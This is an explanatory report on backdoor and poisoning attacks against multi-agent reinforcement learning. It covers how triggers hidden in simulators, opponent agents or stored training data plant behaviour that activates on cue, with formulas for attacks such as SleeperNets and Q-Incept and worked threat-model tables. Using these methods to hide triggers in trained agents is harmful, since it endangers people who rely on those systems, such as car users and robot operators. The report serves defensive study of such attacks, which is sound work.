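# Backdoor attacks on multi-agent reinforcement learning through the environment or other agents

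## Learning agents that share an environment, and what a backdoor is

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a numerical score, and adjusts itself so that later actions score higher. Multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) trains several such programs in a shared environment, such as a video game, a warehouse full of robots or a road junction. A backdoor is behaviour that someone has hidden in a trained program and that appears only when a particular signal, called the trigger, is present. Without the trigger the program does its job well, so ordinary testing tends to miss the backdoor. In a shared environment, another participant can produce the trigger by moving in a certain way, so an attacker doesn't have to doctor an image or falsify a sensor reading.

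### Rewards, returns and a second player

The program that acts is the agent. At each time step it receives an observation of its surroundings and chooses an action, and the environment answers with a reward, which is a single number. The rule that turns observations into actions is the agent's policy, nowadays usually a neural network. Training looks for a policy with a high return, meaning the sum of rewards from now on, with later rewards counting for less:

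$$u = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, which lies between 0 and 1, sets how much weight future rewards get. Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer (2024), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, note that $1-\gamma$ can also be read as the probability that everything stops after the current step. In their example, a Mars rover's battery fails with probability 0.05 after each move, so $\gamma = 0.95$. The action value, or Q-value, $Q(s,a)$, is the return an agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows its policy from then on. Once an agent has good estimates of the Q-values under the best policy, it can act well by taking the action with the highest Q-value.

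A small coordination game from the same textbook shows how a second player affects these numbers. Two agents simultaneously pick A or B. Both receive 10 if the picks match and 0 otherwise. The game repeats forever with $\gamma = 0.9$, and agent 2 always picks A. If agent 1 also always picks A, its return is $10 + 9 + 8.1 + \cdots = 100$, which is its Q-value for A. Its Q-value for B is 90, because it earns nothing in the first round and the return of 100 starts one step later. So agent 1 learns to pick A. If agent 2 then switches to always picking B, the two Q-values swap once agent 1 has adapted, and B becomes the better choice.

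Someone could instead leave agent 2 picking A and edit the game's code so that mismatched picks give a reward of 10 and matched picks give 0. If agent 1 observes only its own picks and rewards, it receives the same rewards as when agent 2 switched to B, so it cannot tell whether its partner or the rules changed.

### The Markov game

The general model for such situations is the Markov game, also known as the stochastic game. In the notation of Albrecht and colleagues it is a tuple

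$$\langle I, S, \{A_i\}, \{R_i\}, T, \mu \rangle$$

where $I$ is the set of agents, $S$ the set of states the environment can be in, $A_i$ the actions open to agent $i$, and $R_i$ that agent's reward function. The transition function $T(s' \mid s, a)$ gives the probability that the environment moves from state $s$ to state $s'$ when the agents together take the joint action $a$, and $\mu$ gives the probabilities of the starting states. "Markov" means that the next state depends on the current state and joint action alone. With a single agent the model shrinks to the Markov decision process (MDP), the standard setting for reinforcement learning.

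Agent $i$ chooses only its own part of the joint action. What it experiences as the behaviour of the world is the true transition function averaged over whatever the others are likely to do:

$$T_i(s' \mid s, a_i) \propto \sum_{a_{-i}} T(s' \mid s, \langle a_i, a_{-i} \rangle) \prod_{j \neq i} \pi_j(a_j \mid s)$$

Here $a_{-i}$ is the actions of all agents except agent $i$, and $\pi_j$ is the policy of agent $j$. The other agents are now part of agent $i$'s environment. If their policies stay fixed, agent $i$ faces an ordinary MDP. *BACKDOORL* (Wang, Javed and colleagues, 2021), which extended backdoors from single agents to two-agent games, used this reduction. If the other agents are also learning, $T_i$ changes as their policies change. This is called non-stationarity, and it is the standard reason why single-agent methods become unreliable with several agents, as *A Policy Gradient Algorithm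 for Learning to Learn in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains.

The formula matters for security because the learner observes only the combined effect of $T$ and the $\pi_j$. An attacker can change $T$ by rewriting the simulator, or change one of the $\pi_j$ by playing as an opponent or teammate. Either change alters the victim's $T_i$, and the training algorithm will fit the victim's policy to the altered $T_i$.

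The equivalence is incomplete because a participant can only choose among outcomes that the rules already allow, while someone who edits the simulator can add new ones. Wang and colleagues give the example of an attacker driving one car, who can change what another car's camera records but cannot make a landmark disappear.

### Opponents, teammates and training as a team

The damage a backdoor can do depends on how the agents' reward functions relate. In a zero-sum game, the purest competitive setting, one side's gain is the other's loss. In a common-reward game, all agents receive the same reward and so form a team. Most real situations, including traffic, fall between these two and are called general-sum. *BehaviorGuard* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes how a backdoor lowers the victim's win rate in competitive play, whereas in a team one misbehaving agent can disrupt the coordination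 of all the others.

Each member of a team usually observes only its surroundings, so it has to act on its own history of observations. A common-reward game with such partial views is formally called a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. One could train a single central policy to choose for every agent, but the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents, so three agents with six actions each already have 216. Each agent could instead learn alone, but then the problem of non-stationarity returns in full.

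The usual compromise is centralised training with decentralised execution. Amato (2024), in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, calls it the most common approach and deliberately describes it loosely because it has no formal definition. During training, the algorithm may use any available information, including the true state and the other agents' observations and policies. After training, each agent acts based on its own history.

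Three algorithms of this kind recur in the literature on backdoors. VDN (value decomposition networks) gives each agent its own Q-function and trains them together so that their sum predicts the team's return. QMIX replaces the sum with a small mixing network whose weights cannot be negative, so that raising one agent's value never lowers the team's and each agent can still find its part of the best joint action alone. MAPPO (multi-agent proximal policy optimisation) trains a separate policy for each agent against one shared critic, a network that estimates the team's return from all the agents' information, and limits how far each policy can move in a single update. *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026) still describes all three among its methods.

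After training, the mixing network and the critic are no longer needed, and each agent keeps only its own network. Someone who buys or downloads a trained team may therefore receive only the individual policies, without the shared networks used to train them. An inspector cannot tell directly from these files whether someone falsified the rewards during training.

### How a policy can remember a trigger

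Because team members have partial views, their policies need memory, and the common way to supply it is a recurrent network. Such a network keeps a hidden state, a list of numbers $z_t$ that it recomputes at every step from the previous hidden state and the new observation:

$$z_t = f(z_{t-1}, o_t)$$

It then chooses the action from $z_t$. This has legitimate uses. For example, an agent that saw an item two steps ago can still walk towards it after the item has left its field of view.

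The hidden state can also record that a trigger has occurred. Suppose a network has been trained to move its hidden state into an unusual region when it receives a certain observation. Even when the later observations are ordinary, the hidden state still differs from what it would have been, so the actions can differ too. A network without memory sees only the current observation, so it could not do this unless the trigger left a visible trace in the environment. A hidden state can also combine pieces of a trigger that arrive at different times, even if no single piece is a trigger by itself.

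For this reason, Wang and colleagues gave their victim an LSTM (long short-term memory), a recurrent network that holds information for longer than simpler ones, so that an opponent might need to show the trigger for as little as one step. Because this memory fades gradually and lasts at most some hundreds of steps, they favoured a victim that loses quickly once triggered. *BLAST* (Fang, Yan and colleagues, 2025), an attack on teams trained with VDN, QMIX and MAPPO, relies on recurrence both to spread the trigger over several observations and to have the harmful actions follow during a period the attacker chooses. The agent may therefore go wrong when nothing odd is on the screen, which matters to anyone reviewing logs.

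### A formal definition

Yu and colleagues give the definition that fits most of the attacks in the literature. Let $\pi^{cl}$ be the clean policy, trained without interference, and $\pi^{tar}$ the behaviour the attacker wants. Let $f_\delta$ be the operation that puts the trigger $\delta$ into an input $x$. A backdoored policy $\pi^{bd}$ then satisfies two conditions:

$$\pi^{bd}(\cdot \mid x) \approx \pi^{cl}(\cdot \mid x)$$

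$$\pi^{bd}(\cdot \mid f_\delta(x)) \approx \pi^{tar}(\cdot \mid f_\delta(x))$$

The dot stands for the whole distribution over actions. The victim chooses actions much as a clean policy would on ordinary inputs, but does what the attacker wants when the input contains the trigger. The attacker's target can be one fixed action or a whole pattern of behavior.

*Beware Untrusted Simulators* (2026) illustrates the two conditions with two tasks. In the first, a simulated car comes to an intersection where another vehicle is turning. The car normally waits a few seconds and then proceeds. When the trigger is in view, it begins to stop but then keeps moving forward and hits the other vehicle. In the second, a robot carries a ball on a plate towards a table, slowly and carefully, until the trigger appears. Then it spins to the left, crashes into a wall and drops the ball.

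Other papers define a backdoor slightly differently. *PolicyGuard* (2026) treats a backdoored policy as a winning policy that switches to a failing one. This suits games but leaves out attackers with a more specific goal than defeat, such as making a car take a particular exit. *Planning Stealthy Backdoor Attacks in MDPs with Observation-Based Triggers* (2025) covers that case by giving the attacker its own reward function to maximise, while the policy stays close to optimal as long as the trigger is inactive. *Cooperative Backdoor Attack in Decentralized Reinforcement Learning with Theoretical Guarantee* (2024) has the strictest requirement for concealment, as its backdoored policy differs from the optimal one only in states that the optimal policy does not normally visit.

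Under that last definition, running the agents normally would never expose the backdoor, because they would only reach states where the two policies agree. In practice, the match seems to be less exact. Yu and colleagues report that the backdoored policies they examined showed small, persistent shifts in their action probabilities even with no trigger present. The first "≈" in the definition is therefore the attacker's goal, and how closely an attack meets it has to be measured.

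### Two neighbouring attacks

Backdoors are easy to confuse with ordinary poisoning, partly because attackers often plant them by poisoning. *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2025) uses "poisoning" for any attack during training that steers the agent towards a policy the attacker designed, whether by falsifying rewards, altering the environment or manipulating observations and actions. When the tampering is unconditional, the resulting damage does not depend on a trigger.

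In the coordination game, suppose someone reverses agent 1's rewards throughout training. Agent 1 will learn to pick B against a partner that picks A, and it will score zero in the first test that uses the true rewards. A backdoored agent 1 would pass that test, because it would pick A and collect its 10 points each round until its partner played B, B, A in that order. From then on, it would pick B.

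The other related attack requires no tampering. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) trained adversaries against fixed, uncorrupted victims in zero-sum games between simulated humanoid robots. The victims were state of the art at the time and had learned by self-play, which should have made them robust. The adversaries reliably beat them by producing observations that the victims handled badly, rather than by playing well, and their behaviour looked random and uncoordinated. Further training protected a victim against a particular adversary, but the same method then found another.

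Teams are similarly vulnerable when an attacker can disturb their inputs. After collecting as few as 1,000 samples, Andam and colleagues did significant damage to deployed teams by adding small perturbations to the agents' observations.

A backdoored policy meeting its trigger and a clean policy meeting an adversarial opponent can look much alike, because in both cases a strong player fails when it encounters something strange. A trustworthy training process guards against planted backdoors but would not have helped the victims in Gleave's work, whose weakness came from normal training. A sensible check is to test the same opponent against an independently trained clean policy. If that policy also fails, a planted trigger is an unlikely explanation. If it does not fail, a backdoor becomes more likely but is not proven, since an adversarial opponent may have been tuned to one victim's flaws.

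### Kinds of trigger

Yu and colleagues sort triggers by duration. An instant trigger fits into a single time step, such as a patch of 3 by 3 pixels in the upper left corner of the screen. A sequential trigger spans more than one step, such as a run of actions over four consecutive steps. *Plan2Cleanse* (2026) sorts triggers by source, separating patches placed on an agent's observation from triggers made of an opponent's moves. The two schemes overlap heavily because attacks that work through another agent mostly use a series of moves.

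Triggers also differ in whether the environment could produce them on its own. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) notes that neural networks usually accept some inputs that their environment never generates. An attacker can use one of these inputs as the trigger. *TrojDRL* (2019), an early attack on single agents, used a grey square in the corner of the image.

*Poisoning Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with In-Distribution Triggers* (2021) named the alternative an in-distribution trigger, meaning a pattern that the environment can itself produce, such as a ball at a specific position, speed and direction. The paper only hypothesized that such triggers are harder to detect. The reasoning holds for a filter that rejects impossible observations, which will catch a grey square but let the ball through.

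However, the environment may produce a natural trigger by accident, and a backdoor that fires during acceptance tests has failed. The attacker therefore needs a rare trigger, which is easy to build from a sequence of events. In an example that Fang and colleagues give for the game StarCraft, an enemy unit moves west and east near the victim over five time steps, so that its horizontal distance alternates between two narrow bands, 0.98 to 1.00 and 0.68 to 0.70. Every move is legal, and no single frame would look unusual to a player.

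A tester also cannot try every possibility. With six actions to choose from, there are 1,296 sequences of four moves and more than 60 million sequences of ten, even without conditions on where the units stand.

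## Listing what an attacker can change, and when

Defenders can't test every possible trigger, so they have to narrow the search by asking who could have planted a backdoor and how. They do this with a threat model, which is a statement of what an attacker knows, wants and can change. For a multi-agent system, most of the threat model fits in a table.

### Drawing up the table

The rows come from the parts of the Markov game: the victim's observations, its rewards, the transitions, the other agents' actions, and the victim's policy. Stored training data gets its own row because someone who can edit the records can change observations, actions and rewards together after the episode has ended. Each row records whether the attacker has no access to the item, can read it, or can change it. Training and deployment need separate entries because the answers are often completely different. For example,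 the author of a driving simulator can influence training but has no control over the car on the road, while another driver can affect the car only after deployment.

Read access matters even without write access, because an attacker who sees the victim's rewards learns which actions turned out well and can tamper where it will have the most effect. Listing access only as "write" can hide limits, so the list should also state how often the attacker can make a change, within what range, and with what knowledge. The attacker in *TooBadRL* (2025), for example, knows the environment's states, actions and transitions and can insert triggers at chosen moments, but does not know the learning rate, the network's structure or its final parameters.

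It also helps to record where the attacker's access comes from. In *Beyond Training-time Poisoning*, Vyas, Caron and colleagues (2025) follow a policy through its supply chain, from downloaded code and software components to the training run, packaging and deployment. They define the point of infection as the earliest compromised stage. If a tampered library plants a backdoor during training, the infection dates from when someone added the library, and retraining with the same library will plant the backdoor again.

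### Five attackers

A contractor who trains the policy can change every row during training. In the setting described in *PNAct* (2025), a paper on backdoors in safety-constrained reinforcement learning, the user hands training to another party or downloads a trained policy, then deploys it directly or trains it a little further. This category also includes attackers who tamper with a finished policy. In one of the two scenarios in *Angel or Demon* (Ma, Lin and colleagues, 2026), the attacker downloads a released agent, adds a backdoor through further training, and republishes it.

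A simulator author can change the transitions and observations but may never see a reward. Popular robotics simulators such as MuJoCo and PyBullet only receive actions and return states, and the user's code computes the rewards. The attacker also doesn't know which task the user will train an agent for, so the attack has to work on any task. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* presents such an attack, called Daze, which neither reads nor changes rewards.

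A supplier of opponents or teammates provides finished policies for the victim to train with. Such a policy sees its own observations and chooses its own actions, as a harmless one would. *Fox in the Henhouse* (Liu, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) showed that this access is enough to plant a backdoor, using an attack called the Supply-Chain Backdoor.

A participant in joint training brings an agent that is still learning, and controls that agent's observations, rewards and policy. Fang and colleagues disrupted a whole team by backdooring only one agent. Centralised training may give such a participant more influence, because a shared critic takes in what every agent reports, including false data.

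Finally, the attacker may be a player who just uses a trigger that someone else planted. This player must know the trigger, but needs no access to training and only has to make ordinary moves at deployment. Liu and colleagues point out that any opponent who knows about the backdoor can exploit it, so the person who planted it need not be present. Andam and colleagues argue that multi-agent systems are more vulnerable once deployed, partly because interfering with training isn't always feasible. That is a fair reason to study attacks on clean policies, but a player who knows a trigger doesn't need to interfere with training, because someone else already has.

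### What published attacks assume

Liu and colleagues compare their attack with six earlier ones by the access each requires. TrojDRL and BACKDOORL appeared earlier in this report. The other four are BAFFLE (2024), which hides backdoors in stored datasets; the Temporal-Pattern Backdoor (2022), whose trigger unfolds over time; MARNet (2022), which targets cooperative teams; and Stop-and-Go (2021), which targets traffic control. In the table below, "yes" means the attacker must read or change the item, and a dash means the setting has no opponent.

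| Attack | Training: victim's observations | Training: victim's rewards | Training: victim's policy | Training: opponent's actions | Deployment: victim's observations | Deployment: opponent's actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrojDRL | yes | yes | no | – | yes | – |
| BAFFLE | yes | yes | no | – | yes | – |
| Temporal-Pattern Backdoor | yes | yes | yes | – | yes | – |
| MARNet | yes | yes | no | no | yes | no |
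| Stop-and-Go | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| BACKDOORL | no | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Supply-Chain Backdoor | no | no | no | yes | no | yes |

The right-hand columns separate attacks that require tampering with the victim's sensors from attacks that another agent can trigger by moving. BACKDOORL and Stop-and-Go already needed only another agent's movement at deployment. Their weakness was the access they required during training. BACKDOORL's attacker builds the victim's policy and so has little need to falsify observations. The "no" in BACKDOORL's first column therefore should not reassure a defender.

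The comparison has no column for transitions, the main thing a simulator author controls, and doesn't record whether the attacker acts during an episode or afterwards. Someone applying it to a real system would need both.

### Tampering during the episode and after it

Rathbun, Amato and Oprea (2024), in *SleeperNets*, named these two options the inner loop and the outer loop. At each time step $t$, an inner-loop attacker sees the state $s_t$ before the agent does and decides whether to insert the trigger. After the agent acts, the attacker replaces the reward with a fixed bonus $+c$ for the target action or a penalty $-c$ for any other action. In some versions, the attacker also overrides the action before the environment carries it out. The attacker must make each decision without knowing how the episode will end.

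An outer-loop attacker waits until the agent finishes the episode, reads the whole record of states, actions and rewards, and alters some of the steps. The agent then trains on the altered record. Because the attacker knows what followed each action, it can work out how much reward it needs to offer to induce the behavior it wants. SleeperNets succeeded while poisoning less than 0.05% of the training observations.

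*Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Rathbun, Oprea and Amato, 2024) illustrates the difference with an example. From the start state, an ordinary action $a$ leads to a state that gives a reward of 1 at every later step, while the target action $a^+$ ends the episode with no reward. With $\gamma = 0.9$, $a$ is worth $0.9 + 0.81 + \dots = 9$. If all genuine rewards lie between 0 and 1, an attacker who stays within that range can give at most 1 for $a^+$ when the trigger is present, so $a$ is still worth more.

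SleeperNets gets around this by subtracting the future. Its basic reward in a triggered state is

$$r' = \mathbb{1}[a = a^+] - \gamma V(s')$$

where the first term is 1 for the target action and 0 otherwise, and $V(s')$ is the value of the next state, which the attacker estimates from the finished episode. Here the next state after $a$ is worth 10, so the attacker sets the reward for $a$ to $-9$. That exactly cancels the 9 to come, leaving $a$ worth 0 and $a^+$ worth 1. The agent learns to take $a^+$.

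But a reward of $-9$ is easy to notice when genuine rewards always fall between 0 and 1. In the Atari game Q\*bert, where rewards have that range, TrojDRL and SleeperNets produced rewards from $-5$ to $+6$. A rule that flags any reward outside the known range catches these with no false alarms, and clipping rewards to the range makes the attacks fail.

The same paper presents Q-Incept, an outer-loop attack that passes the range check. It finds steps where the agent did well, inserts the trigger into the stored observation, and overwrites the stored action with the target action. In the example, a record of "start, $a$, prosper" becomes "start with trigger, $a^+$, prosper", and the learner credits $a^+$ with the good result. The attack reached 100% trigger success in several environments while keeping rewards in their normal range. But the agent never took the stored action, so comparing the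 altered record with a separate log of executed actions would reveal the mismatch.

*SleeperNets* treats inner-loop and outer-loop attacks as requiring equal access, because it assumes that either attacker has broken into the machine that runs the training. *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, which shares its authors, argues instead that an outer-loop attack often needs malware that can reach the training machine's memory, while a malicious simulator can do inner-loop tampering from its normal position. The later view is more useful to a defender, because the two attacks are equally easy only for an intruder who is already inside the machine.

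The outer-loop attacker doesn't always have to break in, either. Vyas and colleagues built a malicious version of the rollout buffer, the software component that holds recent experience for the learner. It checks for a white pixel in the corner of the image and adjusts observations and rewards when it finds one. A developer who installs this component unknowingly gives the attacker the necessary access. Changing the network or training from scratch does not help as long as the buffer remains. The experiments used single agents in six Atari games, but the attack enters through the training software, and multi-agent projects use buffers too.

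### Steering a learner through its peer

An attacker who supplies an opponent cannot edit any record, but can choose how that opponent behaves. *Implicit Poisoning Attacks in Two-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Mohammadi, Nöther and colleagues, 2023) studies an attacker who controls one agent, the peer, while another agent learns. The attacker tries to make the learner adopt a particular target policy by changing only the peer's behavior, leaving the rewards and rules as they were.

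Let $\pi_1^0$ be the peer's default policy, $\pi_1$ the policy that the attacker substitutes, and $\pi_2^\dagger$ the target policy for the victim. The attacker solves

$$\min_{\pi_1} \; \mathrm{Cost}(\pi_1, \pi_1^0) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{Opt}_2^\epsilon(\pi_1) \subseteq \Pi_2^\dagger(\pi_1)$$

The cost measures how far the peer's action probabilities move from their defaults, so a peer with a low cost is hard to notice. $\mathrm{Opt}_2^\epsilon(\pi_1)$ is the set of deterministic policies whose return against $\pi_1$ is within $\epsilon$ of the best. $\Pi_2^\dagger(\pi_1)$ is the set of policies that match the target in every state the victim would visit. The constraint therefore requires any reasonably good learner trained against this peer to end up with the target behaviour.

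Sometimes no peer behaviour can make the victim learn what the attacker wants. In the paper's small example, the peer picks a or b, and the victim picks a, b or nothing. The victim earns 1 for a match, $r$ for doing nothing (with $r$ between 0 and 1), and 0 for a mismatch. The default peer always picks a, so the victim learns a, but the attacker wants it to do nothing. If the peer picks a with probability $q$, the victim can expect $q$ from a and $1-q$ from b. The attacker's best choice is $q = 0.5$, which limits both to 0.5. Doing nothing then beats them by a margin $\epsilon$ only if $r \geq 0.5 + \epsilon$, so with $r = 0.4$ no peer behaviour will work. An attacker who could edit rewards would raise $r$ above 1.

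Mohammadi and colleagues proved that deciding whether a suitable peer policy exists is NP-hard in general, meaning that no known method solves every case efficiently. By contrast, attacks that can change rewards without limit are always feasible. The hardness result concerns the worst case, so it doesn't guarantee a defender's safety. The problem can be solved efficiently when the peer's actions do not affect the transitions and the victim keeps visiting every state. The paper also gives a lower bound on the attack's cost, which grows with how much the victim could gain by departing from the target policy in a single state while the peer behaves normally.

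The experiments included a nine-state navigation task and a warehouse where the victim orders stock and the attacker controls demand. In navigation, the default peer always went left and the attacker wanted the victim to always go right. Mohammadi and colleagues limited the attacker's influence by having the peer follow the attacker's policy only part of the time and its default policy otherwise. The target policy was harder to force when the attacker had less influence. It was also harder to force when the learner was less exact, because the attacker then had to make the target policy better than the alternatives by a wider margin. In two further tasks with neural networks, where agents push towards a goal, the optimised peers generally had a lower attack cost and a higher success rate than simple hand-written ones once the search gave enough weight to the attack goal.

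Forcing a target policy is ordinary poisoning rather than a backdoor, so a test with a normal peer should expose it. To plant a trigger, the peer has to behave normally most of the time and make the target action rewarding only after a particular signal. The opponent that Liu and colleagues supply does this by deliberately losing when the victim responds to the signal as the attacker wants.

### Poisoned records of several agents

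Some agents learn offline, from a fixed dataset of past play. Mohammadi and colleagues note that a peer under the attacker's control can corrupt this data by misbehaving while it is recorded. *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) separates this from edits made after collection. It counts corrupted trajectories for attacks during play, because one altered move can change everything that follows, and individual transitions for later edits. Poisoning rates measured in trajectories are not comparable with rates measured in transitions.

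*Collapsing Sequence-Level Data-Policy Coverage via Poisoning Attack in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) assumes an attacker who provides or processes the data, can alter part of a shared dataset, and needs no expertise in robotics or driving.

With several learners, one edited dataset can mislead all of them together. Wu, McMahan and colleagues (2022), in *Reward-Poisoning Attacks on Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, considered an outsider who changes only the recorded rewards. Their attacker makes the target action dominant for every agent, meaning that it beats that agent's alternatives whatever the others do. For agent $i$, with target action $\pi_i^\dagger(s)$ and a small margin $\iota$, the condition is

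$$Q_i(s, (\pi_i^\dagger(s), a_{-i})) \geq Q_i(s, (a_i, a_{-i})) + \iota$$

for every state, every other action $a_i$ and every combination $a_{-i}$ of the others' actions. In games that last several steps, the condition must hold at each step. The attacker therefore doesn't need to know which learning algorithm the agents use, only that they avoid dominated actions. A linear program, a standard and efficiently solvable kind of optimisation problem, finds the smallest total change in rewards.

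Unless the data include every joint action at every state and time step, the attack may fail against some learners. The minimum change to the data can also grow exponentially with the number of agents. For the most resistant datasets, it is proportional to $nA^{n-1}$, with $n$ agents and $A$ actions each. With six actions, that factor is 108 for three agents and 46,656 for six. Other datasets need almost no change, because the target is already close to dominant. *Data Poisoning to Fake a Nash Equilibrium in Markov Games* (2023) relaxed the goal for two-player zero-sum games. The attacker only has to make the target the unique equilibrium, meaning the only pair of policies from which neither player gains by departing alone.

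These data attacks have no trigger either, but they belong in the threat model because anyone who can edit records this way may also be able to add a trigger to them.

### Is full access realistic?

Recent papers on attacks with limited access tend to dismiss the assumptions of earlier work. Liu and colleagues write that read and write access to the victim "would obviate the need to attack". Vyas and colleagues call the older methods highly impractical outside academic settings, because the attacker must enter a secure training pipeline or manipulate memory directly. But a 2026 paper by Yu and colleagues still gives the attacker complete control of the training process, data and rewards.

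The two sides mostly have different attackers in mind. Complete control is implausible for an outsider when a company trains its own policy on well-guarded machines, but a contractor hired to do the training normally has it. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the BACKDOORL assumption amounts to outsourcing the whole job. The claim that full access removes the need for an attack also seems too strong, because a backdoor keeps working after that access ends. A contractor loses access on delivery, and an intruder may have it for only a week.

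Downloaded policies are the other case where an attacker could realistically have write access. Vyas and colleagues inserted a backdoor by changing a small number of weights in a finished policy. This took minutes on a graphics processor and required no training data. An attacker could then upload the result under a name that resembles the original. However, when Ma and colleagues added backdoors to finished policies through further training, the average trigger success rate on robotic tasks was only 0.178. It rose to 0.326 with sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that favours solutions which tolerate small changes in the weights.

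There is little evidence about how often this happens. Liu and colleagues cite more than 2.6 billion downloads of pre-trained models from Hugging Face, and audits that found exploitable vulnerabilities in over 40% of externally sourced models. These figures show that people rely heavily on outside suppliers, but they do not count backdoored policies. Assuming that the attacker has full control is the cautious choice when designing a defence, but a company deciding where to spend its effort needs to know what access its own suppliers have.

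### A driving policy with two outside suppliers

Suppose a company trains a driving policy on its own machines and writes its own reward function. It licenses a simulator from one vendor and buys policies for the surrounding cars from another. The finished policy will drive on public roads. The company's table might look like this:

| Item | Simulator vendor, in training | Driver vendor, in training | Another road user, in deployment |
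|---|---|---|---|
| Victim's observations | read and write | indirect, by moving its cars | indirect, by moving |
| Victim's rewards | none | none | none |
| Transitions | read and write | none | none |
| Other agents' actions | read and write | write, for its own cars | write, for its own vehicle |
| Stored training data | none, if isolated | none, if isolated | none |
| Victim's policy | none | none | none |

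Neither vendor can use TrojDRL or SleeperNets as published, since both attacks change rewards. The simulator vendor could still use Daze. The driver vendor could try the Supply-Chain Backdoor or implicit poisoning, although implicit poisoning alone should show up when the company tests against independently sourced drivers. On the road, a trigger has to be something the car's sensors can pick up, such as a sequence of manoeuvres or a visible object, so testing for a few altered pixels in the corner of an image is a low priority.

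In that table, "none" depends on the condition "if isolated". A simulator that runs as a library inside the training program usually has the same permissions as the learner, so its vendor might be able to reach the stored data and even the policy. The same applies to drivers supplied as executable code. Running each simulator or driver in a separate process, with access only to the messages it needs, would justify "none".

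Ordinary business decisions can also change the table. If the company uses the simulator's built-in reward function, the simulator vendor gains write access to rewards, and the older attacks become possible. If the company starts from a downloaded policy, the table needs another column, with "write" in the bottom row. And if the simulator comes with its own drivers, the two vendors are one attacker, who can alter the road and the traffic together.

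## Measuring whether a backdoor works and stays hidden

A company that knows what its suppliers could tamper with still has to judge how much harm a published attack would do in its own system, and it may want to run the attack itself as a test. Both tasks require measuring the trigger's effect when it appears and the system's clean performance when it doesn't.

Neither the trigger success rate nor the return without the trigger is very informative alone. In the intersection task from *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, a version of SleeperNets adapted to continuous actions reached a trigger success rate of 99.8%, against 92.3% for Daze. But without the trigger, SleeperNets earned an average return of only 158.6, compared with 226.7 for Daze and 238.4 for a clean policy. A buyer of the car would probably notice that SleeperNets had reduced its return by a third.

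### The formulas

The trigger success rate is the share of triggers after which the victim takes the target action. In the notation used earlier, with $N$ triggers shown and target action $a^+$, it is

$$\text{trigger success rate} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\left[\pi^{bd}(f_\delta(x_i)) = a^+\right]$$

The bracket equals 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. When actions are continuous, such as a steering angle, requiring an exact match is too strict, so the tester accepts any action within a set tolerance of the target. Ma and colleagues used a tolerance of 0.05 on most tasks, and *Beware Untrusted Simulators* used 0.2. An action 0.1 away from the target would fail the first test but pass the second.

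For a team, what matters is usually whether it still wins. Let $W_{cl}$ be the win rate of a clean policy without the trigger, $W_{bd}$ that of the backdoored policy without the trigger, and $W_{bd}^{\delta}$ that of the backdoored policy with it. Then

$$\text{relative fall in win rate} = \frac{W_{cl} - W_{bd}^{\delta}}{W_{cl}} \qquad \text{loss of clean performance} = \frac{W_{cl} - W_{bd}}{W_{cl}}$$

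Replacing each win rate $W$ with the average return $R$ gives the relative fall in return, and the loss of clean performance measured in return:

$$\text{relative fall in return} = \frac{R_{cl} - R_{bd}^{\delta}}{R_{cl}}$$

Percentage changes in return need more care than changes in win rate because the zero point of a return is arbitrary. In the game Lunar Lander, Ma and colleagues report that a backdoored agent scores an average of 244.13 without the trigger and −882.97 with it, a drop of 462% relative to the first figure. Adding 1,000 points to every episode's score would not change the agent's behavior, but the drop would be 91%.

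Ma and colleagues avoid this for clean performance by placing the return on a scale from a random policy's score, $B_l$, to a target score, $B_u$:

$$\text{scaled clean performance} = \text{clip}\left(\frac{R_{bd} - B_l}{B_u - B_l},\ 0,\ 1\right)$$

Clipping sets scores below 0 to 0 and scores above 1 to 1. This works for measuring clean performance, but it would understate the damage in triggered episodes. In Lunar Lander, for example, the triggered agent does far worse than a random policy, which scores −175.10, but both would get a clipped score of 0.

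Tests of a defence add one more ratio. Yu and colleagues use a mitigation rate, which is the share of the lost performance that the defence restores. With $P$ standing for either win rate or return, and $P_{def}$ for the defended policy's result when triggered, this amounts to

$$\text{mitigation rate} = \frac{P_{def} - P_{bd}^{\delta}}{P_{cl} - P_{bd}^{\delta}}$$

### One row of results, worked through

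Fang and colleagues tested BLAST on several StarCraft maps. On the map called 8m, eight agents trained with VDN fight as a team, and one of them carries the backdoor. The clean team won 95.6% of its games. The team with the backdoored agent won 93.7% without the trigger and 3.1% with it. So

$$\text{relative fall in win rate} = \frac{95.6 - 3.1}{95.6} \approx 96.8\%$$

$$\text{loss of clean performance} = \frac{95.6 - 93.7}{95.6} \approx 2.0\%$$

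Fang and colleagues report 96.7% for the first figure. The difference could come from rounding, or from measuring the fall from the backdoored team's 93.7% instead of the clean team's 95.6%, since (93.7 − 3.1) / 93.7 is about 96.7%.

The average returns for the same three cases were 19.55, 19.23 and 10.05. By this measure, clean performance fell by 1.6%, but performance under the trigger fell by only 48.6%. The team earns reward for damaging and killing enemy units, so it can collect about half its usual return in battles it loses. The trigger almost stopped the team from winning, but someone who saw only the returns might conclude that it had halved the team's ability.

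### What "attack success" refers to

Fang and colleagues call the 96.8% an attack success rate. In *Beware Untrusted Simulators* and in Ma's work, the same term means the probability of the target action. *Backdoor Attacks on Multiagent Collaborative Systems* (Chen, Qiu and Zhang, 2022) measures how often the team fails in triggered episodes, counting a timeout as a loss. Wang and colleagues reported that their victims' win rates were 17 to 37 percentage points lower with the trigger than without it. These are relative falls of 52% to 79%.

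Applied to the BLAST row, the measures give these figures:

| Measure | Used by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Relative fall in win rate, compared with the clean team | Fang and colleagues | 96.8% |
| Fall in win rate, compared with the same team untriggered | Wang and colleagues | 90.6 points |
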